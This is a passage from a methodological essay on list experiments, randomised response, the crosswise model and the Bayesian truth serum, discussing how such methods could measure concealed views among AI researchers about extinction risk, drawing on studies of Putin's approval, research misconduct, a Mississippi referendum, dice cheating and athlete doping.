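The treatment group sees these four statements and the one about extinction. Everyone reports how many of the statements are true of them, but not which ones. A researcher in the treatment group who answers "3" may agree with three harmless statements, or with two of them and the one about extinction.

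Because chance decided who saw which list, the harmless statements should add about the same amount to the average count in each group. The estimated share of researchers who agree with the extra statement is therefore

τ = mean count in the treatment group − mean count in the control group.

If the means are 2.35 and 2.10, the difference is 0.25, so an estimated 25% agree with the statement. The team can then ask a similar sample directly whether they agree with it. If only 15% say they do, the estimated sensitivity bias is −10 percentage points.

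Unfortunately, such an estimate is imprecise. If the counts in each group have a standard deviation of 1, the standard error of the difference is √(1/500 + 1/500) = 0.063, and the 95% margin is about 12 points either way. The true share could be from 13% to 37%. A direct question to the same 1,000 people would have a margin of under 3 points.

Real data are just as noisy. Blair and colleagues reprint the counts from a survey of Kenyans after the 2007 election. Subtracting the means gives 20% for people who received money from a party or politician, and 23% for people who voted for one because of such money. People can't be swayed by money they never received, so the extra three points must be an error. The experiment was still informative, because the list estimate for being swayed was clearly higher than the direct one, while the two estimates for receiving money were similar. Kenyans seemed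 willing to admit taking the money, but not that it had influenced their votes.

A list experiment also measures only the share of people above a threshold. A researcher who believes the risk is 40% but would admit to only 10% agrees with the extinction statement either way, so the experiment would miss her understatement.

### Counts that give people away

*Statistical Analysis of List Experiments* (Blair and Imai, 2012) sets out two assumptions behind the subtraction. The first is that adding the sensitive statement does not change how many harmless statements people count. People can lie about the harmless statements, as long as that number is the same with or without the sensitive one. The second is that people count the sensitive statement only if it is true of them, and always count it if it is.

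Either assumption could fail among AI researchers. For example, if the word "extinction" irritates some of the treatment group and they hurry through the list, one in ten of the whole group might fail to count one harmless statement that is true of them. The group's mean would then fall by 0.10, and an estimate that should have been 25% would come out at 15%.

People may also lie about the count because some counts reveal their answer. A researcher in the treatment group who reports five has agreed with every statement, including the one about extinction, and one who reports zero has rejected them all. An academic afraid of seeming alarmist might therefore say four instead of five, and a member of the AI safety community afraid of seeming complacent might say one instead of zero. If 4% of the treatment group lowered their count from five to four, the estimate would fall by four percentage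 points.

Survey teams can make these counts rarer by including harmless statements that hardly anyone would agree with together. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (2026) reports a list experiment on people who use AI to take part in online studies. Only about 1% of respondents who saw the sensitive statement gave the highest possible count.

A list experiment hides individual answers but still produces an estimate for the group. An employee of an AI company may be confident that nobody can identify her answer and still not want to read that 40% of her colleagues expect a serious chance of extinction. She can help lower that figure by leaving the statement out of her count.

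Blair and Imai devised a test for some of these failures. An extra statement can only raise a person's count by one or leave it unchanged. If 30% of the control group and 40% of the treatment group report a count of one or less, the difference must be due to either chance or a design effect, and the test estimates whether chance alone could explain it. But many failures don't produce a pattern like this. If 40% of researchers agree with the extinction statement and a tenth of the treatment group leave something out, the counts can look just like those from a field in which 30% agree.

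### Putin's approval in 2015

Frye, Gehlbach and colleagues (2015), in *Is Putin's Popularity Real?*, asked whether fear was inflating Putin's approval ratings. They placed questions in two nationally representative surveys of about 1,600 people each, run by the Levada Center, a Russian polling organisation, in January and March 2015. When asked directly, 86% of respondents in January and 88% in March said they supported Putin's activities.

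In the list experiments, respondents circled on a card how many politicians from a list they supported. One control list named three party leaders of the time (Vladimir Zhirinovsky, Gennady Zyuganov and Sergei Mironov), and another named three former leaders (Joseph Stalin, Leonid Brezhnev and Boris Yeltsin). The treatment groups saw the same lists with Putin added. In January, people who saw only the party leaders supported 1.11 of them on average, and people who also saw Putin supported 1.92. The difference implies that 81% supported Putin, with a 95% confidence interval from 70% to 91%. The other three experiments gave estimates of 79% or 80%.

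Estimated support for Putin was between five and nine percentage points lower in the list experiments than when people were asked directly. Frye and colleagues concluded that most of his support was genuine, after considering two errors that could have distorted the estimates in opposite directions.

Fear could have made the list estimates too high. A respondent who supported none of the four politicians would reveal that she did not support Putin by answering "zero", so she might say "one" to be safe. In the January experiment with party leaders, 37% of the treatment group said "one". If all of them supported nobody, Putin's support would be 81 − 37 = 44%. But that assumes that nobody supported only Putin, which is hard to believe when many Russians disliked every other politician.

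The estimates could also have been too low because people tend to undercount when a list is longer, an error called artificial deflation. To check for this, the team ran a placebo experiment, which uses an added item that people have no reason to hide. They added Fidel Castro, the former Cuban leader, to a list of other foreign politicians. About 60% of Russians said directly that they supported Castro, but the list estimate was 51%. The nine-point drop was as large as any of the drops for Putin, and fear of the Russian government is unlikely to explain it. A second placebo experiment used a list of items about respondents' sex, marriage and whether they were over 55. It gave the same share of over-55s as the direct question, about 28%, so the undercount seemed to affect only lists of politicians.

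### The same lists five years later

Frye, Gehlbach and colleagues repeated the experiments between November 2020 and June 2022, and published the results in *Is Putin's popularity (still) real?* (2023). Russia had become more repressive by then. The security services had poisoned Alexei Navalny, an opposition leader, in August 2020, and the authorities arrested him when he returned in January 2021. This time the list estimates of Putin's support were 9 to 23 points below the direct ones. Taken alone, they implied that in early 2021 fewer than half of Russians supported him and about one in five was lying about it.

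The team again tested other names, including Brezhnev and Pavel Grudinin, a businessman who had run for president as the Communist candidate.

| Politician | Date | Direct question | List experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Putin | March 2021 | 63% | 40% and 44% |
| Castro | March 2021 | 56% | 34% |
| Navalny | March 2021 | 22% | 23% |
| Brezhnev | June 2021 | 61% | 39% |
| Grudinin | June 2021 | 30% | 18% |
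| Putin | June 2022 | 84% | 63% |
| Castro | June 2022 | 54% | 40% |

If fear caused the gap for Putin, Russians must have been about as afraid to say they didn't support Brezhnev, who died in 1982, or Castro, yet willing to speak freely about Navalny just after his arrest. Frye and colleagues find it more plausible that the lists undercounted support for every politician, and that Putin was about as popular as the polls suggested. They do not rule out some dishonesty. If the list undercounted Navalny's support by as much as Grudinin's, Navalny's true support was about 35%, and some of his supporters may have hidden their views when asked directly.

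Nobody knows what caused the undercount. One cause may be careless respondents who choose a number at random. Their average answer would be 1.5 on a list of three names and 2 on a list of four, a difference of 0.5, so they would pull every estimate towards 50%. This could explain part of the drop for a very popular politician. But random answers would have raised Grudinin's 30%, and the list estimate was lower, at 18%.

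The problem isn't limited to lists of politicians. In June 2022 the team tried control statements such as "I am satisfied with my income level", and the gaps grew to 29 points for Putin and 31 for Castro. The team had also switched from paper questionnaires to tablets since 2015, though they don't know why that would matter. Another team surveyed Russians online and found that a similar list overstated Putin's support.

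In a survey of AI researchers, the undercount would hide understatement among academics and create the appearance of exaggeration in the AI safety community. Suppose that lists undercount by ten points. If 40% of academics privately agree with the extinction statement but only 30% say so when asked directly, the list estimate will also be 30%, and the survey team will wrongly conclude that academics are candid. If 80% of the safety community agree and all of them say so, the list estimate will be 70%, and the team will wrongly conclude that one member in ten is pretending to be worried.

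Frye and colleagues recommend that every list experiment include a placebo. For AI researchers, the placebo could be "I think the chance that people land on Mars by 2040 is 10% or more", which few would mind admitting and which has the same form as the statement about extinction. The team could subtract the placebo's gap from the gap for extinction, but the result would be even noisier. In June 2022, subtracting the 14-point gap for Castro from the 21-point gap for Putin leaves 7 points, with a margin of error of roughly 12 if the two errors are independent. The correction also assumes that the undercount is the same for both statements, which may be false.

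List experiments measure changes in support more reliably than its level, as long as the undercount stays constant. Between June 2021 and June 2022, Putin's support rose by 15 points when people were asked directly and by 15 to 17 points in the list experiments. This suggests that his popularity really increased after Russia invaded Ukraine.

### Thirty years of list experiments

Blair and colleagues tried to find every list experiment conducted by the end of 2017. They found 487 and analysed the 264 for which they had both a direct and a list estimate and in which the researchers had expected a bias in a particular direction. The averages below include the corrections in *Errata on Blair, Coppock and Moor (2020)*, which changed none of the review's conclusions. A positive number means more people claimed the view or behaviour when asked directly than the list estimate implied.

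| Subject | Expected error in direct answers | Direct minus list, in points | Experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support for authoritarian regimes | Too high | +14.2 | 21 |
| Criticism of authoritarian regimes | Too low | −8 | 13 |
| Selling one's vote | Too low | −8.4 | 19 |
| Voting in elections | Too high | +7 | 10 |
| Racial prejudice | Too low | +3.8 | 9 |
| Religious prejudice | Too low | −1 | 12 |
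| Prejudice about sexual orientation | Too low | −1.0 | 16 |

Blair and colleagues were surprised that none of the averages for prejudice was distinguishable from zero. Either people were open about the prejudices these surveys covered, or the lists did not make them feel safe enough to admit more.

An academic who fears looking foolish is probably more like a person who fears looking bigoted than a citizen who fears prison, which would suggest a small bias. Staff at AI companies could lose their jobs if their employer learned of an unwelcome answer, so their bias might be larger. But the averages are a loose guide to any particular group. For a new subject where researchers expect direct answers to be too low, the review's 95% range for the true bias runs from −26 to +19 points.

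The review also contains weak evidence that lists undercount in general. Across all subjects, direct answers were on average 12 points above the list estimates when researchers expected direct answers to be too high, but only 3.5 points below them when researchers expected direct answers to be too low. If direct answers were really off by 8 points in each direction and lists typically undercounted by 4, the gaps would be 12 and 4 points, almost exactly what the review found. This isn't proof, because the two sets of experiments covered different subjects, and people may be more willing to exaggerate loyalty than to deny prejudice. But direct answers may understate hidden views by more than the published average.

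Of the 166 experiments with enough data, 160 passed Blair and Imai's test. That is only mildly reassuring, because an experiment can pass the test and still undercount, and researchers may not have published experiments that failed. For most subjects nobody knows the true share, but researchers have checked the method against at least one public vote.

### When a list is worth the noise

A noisy method can still come closer to the truth than a biased one. Blair and colleagues give the variance of a list estimate, with half of *N* respondents in each group, as

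V = [π\*(1 − π\*) + 4v + 4c] / (N − 1).

Here π\* is the true share who hold the sensitive view, *v* is the variance of the count of harmless statements, and *c* is the covariance between that count and the sensitive view. In the experiments they reviewed, *v* averaged 0.75 and *c* averaged 0.025. If half the population holds the view, the terms in the bracket are 0.25, 3 and 0.1, so nearly all the noise comes from the harmless statements.

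With 1,000 respondents, the standard error is 5.8 points for the list and about 1.6 for a direct question. The direct question also has a bias of δ points. Adding squared bias to variance, the list is more accurate when

δ² + 1.6² > 5.8²,

that is, when the bias is larger than 5.6 points. With 2,000 respondents, the threshold is 3.9 points. These thresholds assume that the list itself has no bias, so an undercount like the one in Russia would raise them considerably.

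Showing that a bias exists requires many more people than estimating a share. With 1,000 respondents, an experiment has an 80% chance of detecting a bias only if the bias is more than 16 points. Even with 2,000, it would often miss a bias of 10 points. A list experiment would need 28,000 respondents to be as precise as a direct question to 2,000. By these standards, 98 of the 264 experiments in the review were so small that a direct question would probably have been more accurate, and only 59 were large enough to detect a typical bias reliably.

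Survey teams can reduce the noise with a double list experiment. Every respondent sees two lists of different harmless statements, one of which, chosen at random, also includes the sensitive statement. Averaging the two estimates halves the variance, as doubling the sample would. However, respondents may answer the second list differently after seeing the first. In the experiment on AI-assisted submissions, the order effect was 6.7 points, with a confidence interval from −3.6 to 17.2, so it may have been due to chance.

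Another option is to ask everyone directly first and rely on the list only for those who say no. This reduces the variance by 12% to 50%, but it assumes that everyone who says yes is telling the truth. If some members of the AI safety community exaggerate, the team will count their false answers as true.

### Two groups hiding opposite answers

No list experiment on AI researchers seems to have been published. *Hidden Topics* (Chupilkin, 2026) reports one on language models, which found approval of mass surveillance in all three models tested. A team that ran one on researchers would face an unusual difficulty, because different groups of researchers may be hiding opposite answers.

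Hatz and Randahl (2024) used computer simulations to study this problem in *When Sensitivity Bias Varies Across Subgroups*. Opposite errors can cancel out, as they can when company staff misreport in both directions. If sixty academics falsely deny agreeing with the extinction statement and sixty members of the AI safety community falsely claim to agree, the direct question and the list will give the same total. Hatz and Randahl also found that a common diagnostic test can wrongly indicate that such an experiment has failed, which might lead researchers to abandon a sound study.

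They advise researchers to predict which groups will hide which answers, and to analyse those groups separately. This is good advice, but following it requires many respondents. According to Blair and colleagues, even with 2,000 respondents, a list experiment can reliably detect a difference between two groups only if the shares who hold a view differ by more than 20 percentage points. Comparing the groups' biases also takes very large samples.

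## Randomised answers and scientists' admissions of misconduct

Randomised response hides each answer behind noise from a chance device with known odds, whereas most of the noise in a list experiment comes from the harmless statements. Randomised response is more precise than a list experiment with the same number of respondents. A Dutch team has used it to ask thousands of scientists whether they had made up data. In a survey of AI researchers, its main danger is that careless answers can be mistaken for hidden beliefs.

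### Warner's spinner

Stanley Warner proposed the method in 1965. *Do they really wash their hands?* (2021) illustrates it with exam cheating. The respondent spins a spinner that the interviewer cannot see. Depending on where it stops, she answers either "Have you ever used a cheat sheet?" or "Have you never used a cheat sheet?" The interviewer hears "yes" or "no" without knowing which question she answered.

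With AI researchers, the sensitive statement could be "I think the chance that AI causes human extinction is 10% or more", and its opposite would put the chance below 10%. Let *p* be the probability that the spinner selects the sensitive statement, and π the share of researchers who agree with it. Those who agree say "yes" when they get that statement, and everyone else says "yes" when they get the opposite. The share who say "yes" is therefore

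λ = pπ + (1 − p)(1 − π).

The survey team chose *p* and can observe λ, so π is the only unknown. Multiplying out gives λ = (2p − 1)π + (1 − p), and so

π = (λ − (1 − p)) / (2p − 1).

Suppose the spinner selects the sensitive statement 75% of the time and 40% of 1,000 researchers say "yes". If nobody agreed with the statement, 25% would still say "yes", because the spinner would select its opposite that often. Subtracting 0.25 from 0.40 and dividing by 0.50 gives 0.30, so an estimated 30% agree.

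Dividing by 2p − 1 also magnifies the sampling error. From the general formula that Höglinger and Jann (2018) give in *More is not always better*, the variance with *n* respondents is about

V = λ(1 − λ) / [n(2p − 1)²] = π(1 − π)/n + p(1 − p) / [n(2p − 1)²].

The first term is the variance of a direct question that everyone answers honestly, and the second is the variance added by the spinner. In the example, the terms are 0.21/1,000 and 0.75/1,000, so the standard error is 3.1 percentage points. A direct question would have a standard error of 1.4 points, and a list experiment about 6 points.

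A spinner that selects the sensitive statement more often gives a more precise estimate but less protection. With *p* at 0.75, a "yes" raises the probability that a researcher agrees from 30% to 56% (0.75 × 0.30 / 0.40). With *p* at 0.9, the standard error falls to 1.9 points, but a "yes" raises that probability to 79%. With *p* at 0.5, the answers provide no information about what researchers believe. An employer who got hold of the answers could never prove what anyone believed, but could make a fairly good list of who probably agreed.

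### Birthdays instead of spinners

In 2008 Yu, Tian and Tang published the crosswise model, which replaces the spinner with a fact about the respondent's life. She reads the sensitive statement next to a harmless one, such as "My mother was born in January, February or March". She then says only whether her answers are the same (both true or both false) or different.

"Same" means that she agrees with the sensitive statement if her mother was born in those months, and that she disagrees if not. Her mother's birthday therefore replaces the spinner in determining, with a known probability, whether her answer refers to the statement or its opposite. If *p* is now the share of people for whom the harmless statement is true, the share who say "same" is again pπ + (1 − p)(1 − π), and the estimator and variance are the same as Warner's.

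Atsusaka and Stevenson (2020), in *A Bias-Corrected Estimator for the Crosswise Model with Inattentive Respondents*, give an example about willingness to bribe a police officer. If 65% of respondents say "same" and the harmless statement, about a birthday, is true of 25%, then the estimated share willing to bribe an officer is π = (0.65 − 0.75) / (−0.5) = 0.20. The calculation assumes that birthdays are unrelated to attitudes to bribery and that the 25% is correct. Neither assumption is likely to cause much error.

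With the crosswise model, respondents don't need a coin or a spinner, and neither answer sounds like a confession. With a spinner, an innocent person has to say "yes" whenever she gets the opposite question, which some people are reluctant to do because it could look like an admission. *Can detailed instructions and comprehension checks increase the validity of crosswise model estimates?* reports that by 2020 the model had produced higher estimates than direct questions for xenophobia, plagiarism and tax evasion, among other subjects. Researchers usually took the higher estimates to mean that respondents had answered more honestly.

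### Dutch scientists on faking data

AI researchers may worry about their reputations when they answer a question about extinction. Scientists have far more to lose by admitting that they faked data, so a survey that asked whether they had is a demanding test of whether researchers will use these methods at all.

*Prevalence of questionable research practices, research misconduct and their potential explanatory factors* (Gopalakrishna, ter Riet and colleagues, 2022) reports the results of the Dutch National Survey on Research Integrity. The survey team tried to reach every academic researcher at the country's 22 universities and university medical centres. Only eight supported the survey and supplied email addresses, so the team collected the rest from websites and publication records. Kantar Public, a market research company, sent 63,778 emails. It did not store respondents' IP addresses,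 and it passed only anonymous answers to the survey team.

In all, 6,813 people completed the questionnaire, or about 11% of the emails sent. At the eight supporting institutions the response rate was 21%. The team could not calculate a reliable rate for the other fourteen, because it did not know how many of the addresses it had collected belonged to eligible researchers.

Randomised response takes longer than a direct question, so the team used it only for the two most serious offences. An estimated 4.3% of respondents had fabricated data or results in the previous three years (95% confidence interval 2.9% to 5.7%), and 4.2% had falsified them (2.8% to 5.6%). An estimated 8.3% had done at least one of the two. *How Many Scientists Fabricate and Falsify Research?* (Fanelli, 2009) had pooled earlier surveys and found that about 2% of scientists admitted fabricating, falsifying or modifying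 data at least once.

We can't conclude that randomised response led three-quarters of guilty scientists to admit misconduct they would otherwise have denied. Gopalakrishna and colleagues did not put the same questions directly to a random part of their sample, so nobody knows what Dutch scientists would have admitted without the extra protection. Fanelli's surveys covered other countries and earlier years, and Gopalakrishna and colleagues note that surveys published after 2011 tend to find more misconduct.

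They also acknowledge that they could not check how well their respondents represented Dutch researchers, because no national figures used the same eligibility criteria. Scientists who had faked data may have avoided a survey on research integrity.

The figures for smaller groups are very uncertain. In the arts and humanities, the survey's estimates are 0.7% for fabrication, 6.1% for falsification and 8.4% for at least one of the two. These cannot all be right, because the last figure cannot exceed the sum of the other two. Even with nearly 7,000 respondents, the team could not tell whether doctoral students were more or less likely than professors to fake data. A survey of AI researchers would probably have fewer respondents and the same difficulty comparing career stages.

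Smaller surveys can give impossible estimates for the whole sample. *Estimating the prevalence of researcher misconduct* describes a survey of British biologists that used direct, list and crosswise questions. When asked directly, 1.1% admitted taking other people's ideas, but the list and crosswise estimates were both below zero.

### A referendum with a known result

Nobody knows how many Dutch scientists faked data, so surveying them can't show whether a method gives correct answers. Testing that requires a subject on which people are reluctant to be honest but the truth is on record. In *An Empirical Validation Study of Popular Survey Methodologies for Sensitive Questions*, Rosenfeld, Imai and Shapiro (2015) used a November 2011 vote in Mississippi, where voters rejected an amendment declaring that life begins at conception by 58% to 42%. A poll the day before had found only 44% planning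 to vote against it.

The team telephoned people who, according to state records, had voted in that election. It chose 19 counties where the "no" vote was unexpectedly high for such Republican areas, because voters there seemed especially likely to hide how they had voted. About 65% of voters in those counties voted "no". The team asked 2,655 people directly how they had voted, most of them after they had answered one or two randomly assigned indirect questions.

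The team used a version of randomised response that forces some of the answers. Respondents tossed a coin and said "yes" if it came up heads or if they had voted for the amendment, and "no" otherwise. Since half of all tosses come up heads, the share saying "yes" should be ½ + π/2, where π is the share who voted for the amendment. Of those who answered, 68.5% said "yes", so π is 37% and the implied "no" vote is 63%, very close to the true figure. When asked directly how they had voted, only 40% of those who answered said they had voted "no".

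The endorsement experiment was the least direct method. Everyone in it rated the governor, Phil Bryant, but a random half first heard that he had campaigned for the amendment. If that information makes people like him less, they presumably opposed the amendment. His unfavourable rating was 27% among those who heard about his campaign and 24% among the rest. To estimate votes from such a small shift, the team needed a statistical model and had to assume that people vote in line with their attitudes.

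The error in the table is the estimated "no" share minus the true share, averaged over the 19 counties. The team first weighted the answers to make the sample more representative.

| Method | People asked | Did not answer | Average error, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 2,655 | 19% | −23.6 |
| List experiment | 1,352 | 2% | −14.9 |
| Endorsement experiment | 1,841 | under 1% | +6.9 |
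| Randomised response | 943 | 13% | +4.0 |

This is the best evidence for randomised response, but there are signs that the close match was partly luck. Of the people who told the team how their practice toss came out, 65% said heads, when about half should have. Some may have said so without tossing a coin. On one assumption about how such people answered the amendment question, the estimated "no" vote falls to 55%. But if 65% of respondents also behaved as though their second toss had come up heads, only 3.5 of the 68.5 points would come from people who got tails and had voted for the amendment, and the estimated "no" vote would be 90%.

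The list experiment did worse than randomised response, but it also failed the test that Blair and Imai devised, so a better list might have been more accurate. Only about 5% of the people the team tried to reach took part in the survey. The team chose counties where it expected concealment, so the 24-point error in the direct answers is not a reasonable guess at the error among AI researchers.

An endorsement experiment on AI researchers could ask everyone to rate a proposed safety standard, and tell a random half that its sponsors think AI has a 10% chance of causing extinction. No answer would reveal a respondent's own estimate. But a researcher who agrees with the sponsors' estimate might dislike their politics, and one who disagrees might still like the standard. The experiment would therefore measure how researchers feel about people who are worried about AI, not how worried they are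 themselves.

### Cheating at dice

The Mississippi team could not tell whether false denials and false admissions had partly cancelled out, because no record shows how each person voted.

Höglinger and Jann recruited 6,505 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small online tasks for pay, and offered a $2 bonus for winning a game with a digital die. Some players had to roll a six. The software recorded every roll, so the researchers knew who had lied. Other players had to predict the roll in their heads and then say whether they had been right. The researchers couldn't tell which of these players had lied, but honest players should win one time in six, so they could estimate how many cheated from the excess wins. About 5% cheated in the rolling game and 25% in the prediction game.

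Later in the survey, Höglinger and Jann asked the players whether they had reported their result honestly. They randomly assigned each player to a direct question, the crosswise model or one of two older forms of randomised response. In the prediction game, the estimated cheating rate was about 15% with the crosswise model and below 5% with the other methods. The actual rate was 25%, so the crosswise model clearly performed best by the usual standard.

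But Höglinger and Jann could also apply the crosswise formula to honest players alone, where the result should have been zero. It was 11% in the prediction game and 12% in the other game. Among cheats in the prediction game, it was 28%. For every 100 players in that game, the formula therefore counted about 7 genuine admissions (25 cheats × 0.28) and 8 false ones (75 honest players × 0.107), so more than half of the 15% estimate came from players who had not cheated.

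In the game where few people cheated, false admissions led the crosswise model to overstate cheating by about 8 points, while the direct question was almost exactly right.

Only 10% of cheats in the prediction game confessed when asked directly. The crosswise model made cheats more honest, but 72% still hid their cheating, even though no one could have learned their answer. The older forms of randomised response produced few more confessions than the direct question. In one of them, an instruction on the screen told some people to say "yes" regardless of the truth. Some honest players would not do so, which led to negative estimates of the cheating rate. The Dutch survey also required respondents to answer "yes" or "no", so the same reluctance could have led it to understate misconduct.

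Höglinger and Jann suspect that the false admissions came from confusion, because honest players almost never confessed by mistake when asked directly. They also caution that the result may not hold for other people and subjects. AI researchers are used to reasoning about probability and should find the instructions easier than most people do, but they may also be in more of a hurry.

### How 5% becomes 12%

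A respondent who picks "same" or "different" at random chooses each about half the time. In a group where everyone did this, λ would be 0.5, and the crosswise formula would give π = (0.5 − (1 − p)) / (2p − 1) = 0.5 for any *p*. Careless respondents therefore affect the estimate as though half of them held the sensitive view. If a share *r* of the sample answers at random, the expected estimate is

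(1 − r)π + r/2 = π + r(0.5 − π).

Suppose that 5% of a group of researchers think extinction from AI is at least 50% likely, that all of them say so when asked directly, and that 15% of respondents answer the crosswise question at random. The crosswise estimate will be 0.85 × 5% + 0.15 × 50% = 11.75%. A survey team that compared this with the 5% from the direct question would wrongly conclude that more than half of the researchers who held this view were hiding it.

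Fifteen per cent is realistic. Atsusaka and Stevenson cite estimates that 12% to 30% of respondents in crosswise surveys answer inattentively. In the dice experiment, if 21% to 24% of honest players had answered at random, that would have been enough to explain the false admissions.

The error goes the other way when most people hold the view. If 80% of the AI safety community think extinction is at least 10% likely and 15% answer at random, the estimate is 75.5%. Some members would then seem to have exaggerated their worry when asked directly. Careless answers can therefore create a false appearance of understatement in one group and overstatement in another, the two effects that a survey of AI researchers would be meant to detect.

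Careless answers may have distorted many published findings. Atsusaka and Stevenson recalculated the results of crosswise studies published since 2008, assuming various shares of respondents had answered carelessly. In many of the studies, the difference from direct questioning would be statistically significant only if fewer than 20% of respondents had done so.

### Correcting for careless answers

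The simplest remedy is to test whether respondents understood the instructions and drop those who did not. This works only if the people dropped hold the sensitive view as often as everyone else. A team could instead ask people whether they had answered at random, and in several studies between 2% and 19% admitted it. But someone who answered the original question at random may not answer this one carefully or honestly.

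Atsusaka and Stevenson propose adding a second crosswise question about something that nobody has done, such as paying a bribe to reach the top of a waiting list for an organ transplant. If the harmless statement paired with it is true of 25% of people, 75% of attentive respondents should say "same". If only 71.25% do, the attentive share is (0.7125 − 0.5) / 0.25 = 85%, so 15% answered at random. Rearranging the formula for the expected estimate then gives

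π = (0.1175 − 0.075) / 0.85 = 0.05,

which is the true share in the example.

In Atsusaka and Stevenson's simulations, this correction recovers the true share even when people who hold the sensitive view are more careless than the rest. But it assumes that people are equally careless on both questions and that neither question affects answers to the other. Presenting the questions in random order and making them look alike should help meet these assumptions. For AI researchers, the second statement could be "I think the chance that AI causes human extinction this week is 10% or more", although some would probably treat it as a joke.

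The correction adds a lot of noise because the team also has to estimate the number of careless people. With 1,000 respondents and independent errors in the two questions, the corrected 5% would have a margin of error of about 9 percentage points. The team would no longer report concealment that did not exist, but it would also miss a good deal of real concealment.

Sayed, Cruyff and colleagues (2024) tried other corrections in *The Extended Crosswise Model Adjusted for Random Answering*, using four surveys that asked elite athletes whether they had intentionally doped in the previous year. The surveys used an extended version of the crosswise model, in which the harmless statement is true for one-fifth of one random half of the sample and four-fifths of the other. The shares answering "same" in the two halves should then add up to 100%. If they don't, some people must prefer one answer regardless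 of the truth, and the team estimated that 9% to 13% always chose "different". Random answers are harder to detect because they move both shares towards 50%, which leaves the total at 100%.

To estimate how many athletes answered at random, the team added a control question whose correct answer it already knew for each athlete. Someone who guesses will get it right half the time, so the share of athletes who guessed should be twice the share of wrong answers. The team also gave less weight to athletes who finished suspiciously fast.

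| Survey | Athletes | Doping estimate before corrections | After all corrections | 95% interval after corrections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 354 | 16.6% | 5.5% | 0% to 17.7% |
| B | 325 | 37.4% | 28.0% | 14.7% to 41.3% |
| C | 915 | 25.1% | 16.1% | 7.1% to 24.8% |
| D | 813 | 16.1% | 10.7% | 2.7% to 18.2% |

All four estimates fell by at least a quarter, which suggests that careless answers and the preference for "different" had inflated them. But nobody knows how many athletes had doped, so the corrected figures could still be wrong.

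There was also a problem with the control question, which asked athletes whether they held a licence or accreditation. All of them did, but some apparently did not know, because their sports associations had arranged it. Doubling the share of wrong answers would have given an estimate that 27% of respondents in survey D were careless. Sayed and colleagues used a more complicated method to allow for the misunderstanding and arrived at 1%. Using 27% in their formulas would have reduced the doping estimate to zero. They recommend a simpler control question, such as whether a picture on the screen shows an aeroplane.

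Evidence also suggests that carelessness does not fully explain the crosswise model's higher estimates. In *More than random responding*, Meisters, Hoffmann and Musch (2022) tried to separate the effect of random answers from that of greater honesty. According to Sayed and colleagues, they compared desirable and undesirable traits, both common and rare, and found that random answers had only a minor effect. Common undesirable traits are especially informative because greater honesty should raise the estimate, while random answers should lower it towards 50%. In *Nothing but the truth?*, Hoffmann, Meisters and Musch (2021) report an earlier experiment with 1,946 students. Telling the students to make themselves look good badly distorted their direct answers about a traffic offence but did not affect the crosswise estimate.

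Zieliński (2026), in *Robustness against lying of the confidence interval for a fraction of population*, simulated crosswise surveys of 10,000 people and found that 95% confidence intervals still contained the true share about 95% of the time when respondents lied a little. This is less reassuring than it sounds, because Zieliński assumed that overstatements and understatements cancel out. That is unlikely among academics if nearly all of those who misreport play down their worry. The assumption also excludes careless answers that push the estimate towards 50%.

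The simplest protection may be to choose a statement that about half of the group agrees with, because the bias r(0.5 − π) disappears when π is 50%. AI Impacts found that roughly 40% of published AI researchers put the chance of extinction or a similar outcome at 10% or more. If that is right, random answers from 15% of them would raise a crosswise estimate by only 1.5 points. The AI safety community's median answer at the 2026 summit was 25%, so its statement should name a figure closer to 25%. If the two groups read different statements, the team could not compare their levels of worry, but it could still compare direct and crosswise answers within each group.

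## Rewards for truthful answers and psychologists' research practices

List experiments and randomised response make honesty safer, but they don't give respondents a reason to think hard about their answers. Forecasting contests give them one by offering prizes for accuracy. In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's panel of AI experts gave a median probability of 60% that AI would substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. The institute will know by then whether this happened and can credit the experts whose forecasts were closest.

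Prizes for accuracy can't reward truthful forecasts of catastrophe in the same way. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a panel's estimates of the chance that, by 2100, AI will cause a catastrophe in which more than a tenth of humanity dies within five years. The median expert said 10% if AI progress is rapid up to 2030, and 2% if it is slow. Nobody can check these estimates for decades, and if AI caused human extinction, nobody would be alive to receive a prize. Some researchers have therefore designed rules that score each person's answers by comparing them with other people's.

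### The Bayesian truth serum

Drazen Prelec, of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, published the Bayesian truth serum in 2004. Each respondent gives her own answer to a question and predicts what share of respondents will choose each possible answer. An answer earns points if it turns out to be more common than people predicted:

points for an answer = log(share who gave it / average predicted share).

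Suppose that 30% of researchers say the risk of catastrophe is 10% or more, and that the average prediction was that 15% would say so. (The average is a geometric mean, so predictions of 5% and 45% would average 15%.) Everyone who gave that answer earns log(30/15) = 0.69 points, using natural logarithms. People had expected 85% to give the other answer, so the 70% who gave it each earn log(70/85) = −0.19. In the NLP metasurvey, the average guess about the catastrophe statement was almost exactly right, so respondents would not have gained or lost much with either answer.

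Respondents also earn points for predicting well. If *w* is the share who gave the worried answer and *q* is a respondent's prediction of that share, she adds

w log(q/w) + (1 − w) log((1 − q)/(1 − w)).

This is zero for a perfect prediction and negative for any other. When *w* is 30%, she loses 0.07 points for predicting 15% and 0.32 for predicting 5%. When the two parts are weighted equally, all respondents' points add up to zero, so respondents are competing with one another.

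### When honesty pays

The rule gives people a reason to answer truthfully, even though it seems to reward unusual opinions, because a person's own view is evidence about how common that view is.

Suppose everyone agrees that either 60% or 20% of the field is worried, and that the two are equally likely. A worried researcher is three times as likely to exist in the first case, so she gives it a 75% chance and predicts that 50% of the field is worried (0.75 × 60 + 0.25 × 20). An unworried researcher gives the first case only a one-in-three chance and predicts 33%. If everyone answers honestly and predicts in this way, the answers earn the following points:

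| Answer | If 60% are worried | If 20% are worried |
|---|---|---|
| "Worried" | +0.34 | −0.59 |
| "Not worried" | −0.34 | +0.24 |

The worried researcher gives the two columns weights of 75% and 25%. She expects to earn 0.11 points if she tells the truth and to lose 0.19 if she says she is not worried. The unworried researcher gives them weights of one-third and two-thirds, and expects to earn 0.05 points by telling the truth and to lose 0.28 by lying. Each expects the rest of the field to underestimate how common their own view is, because some of the people making predictions hold the opposite view.

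Honesty is therefore an equilibrium, meaning that nobody can expect to gain by lying while everyone else is honest. There are others. Respondents would earn the same points if they all reversed their answers and expected everyone else to do so too, although such coordination is hard to imagine in practice. The proof also requires enough respondents that one person's answer hardly changes the totals.

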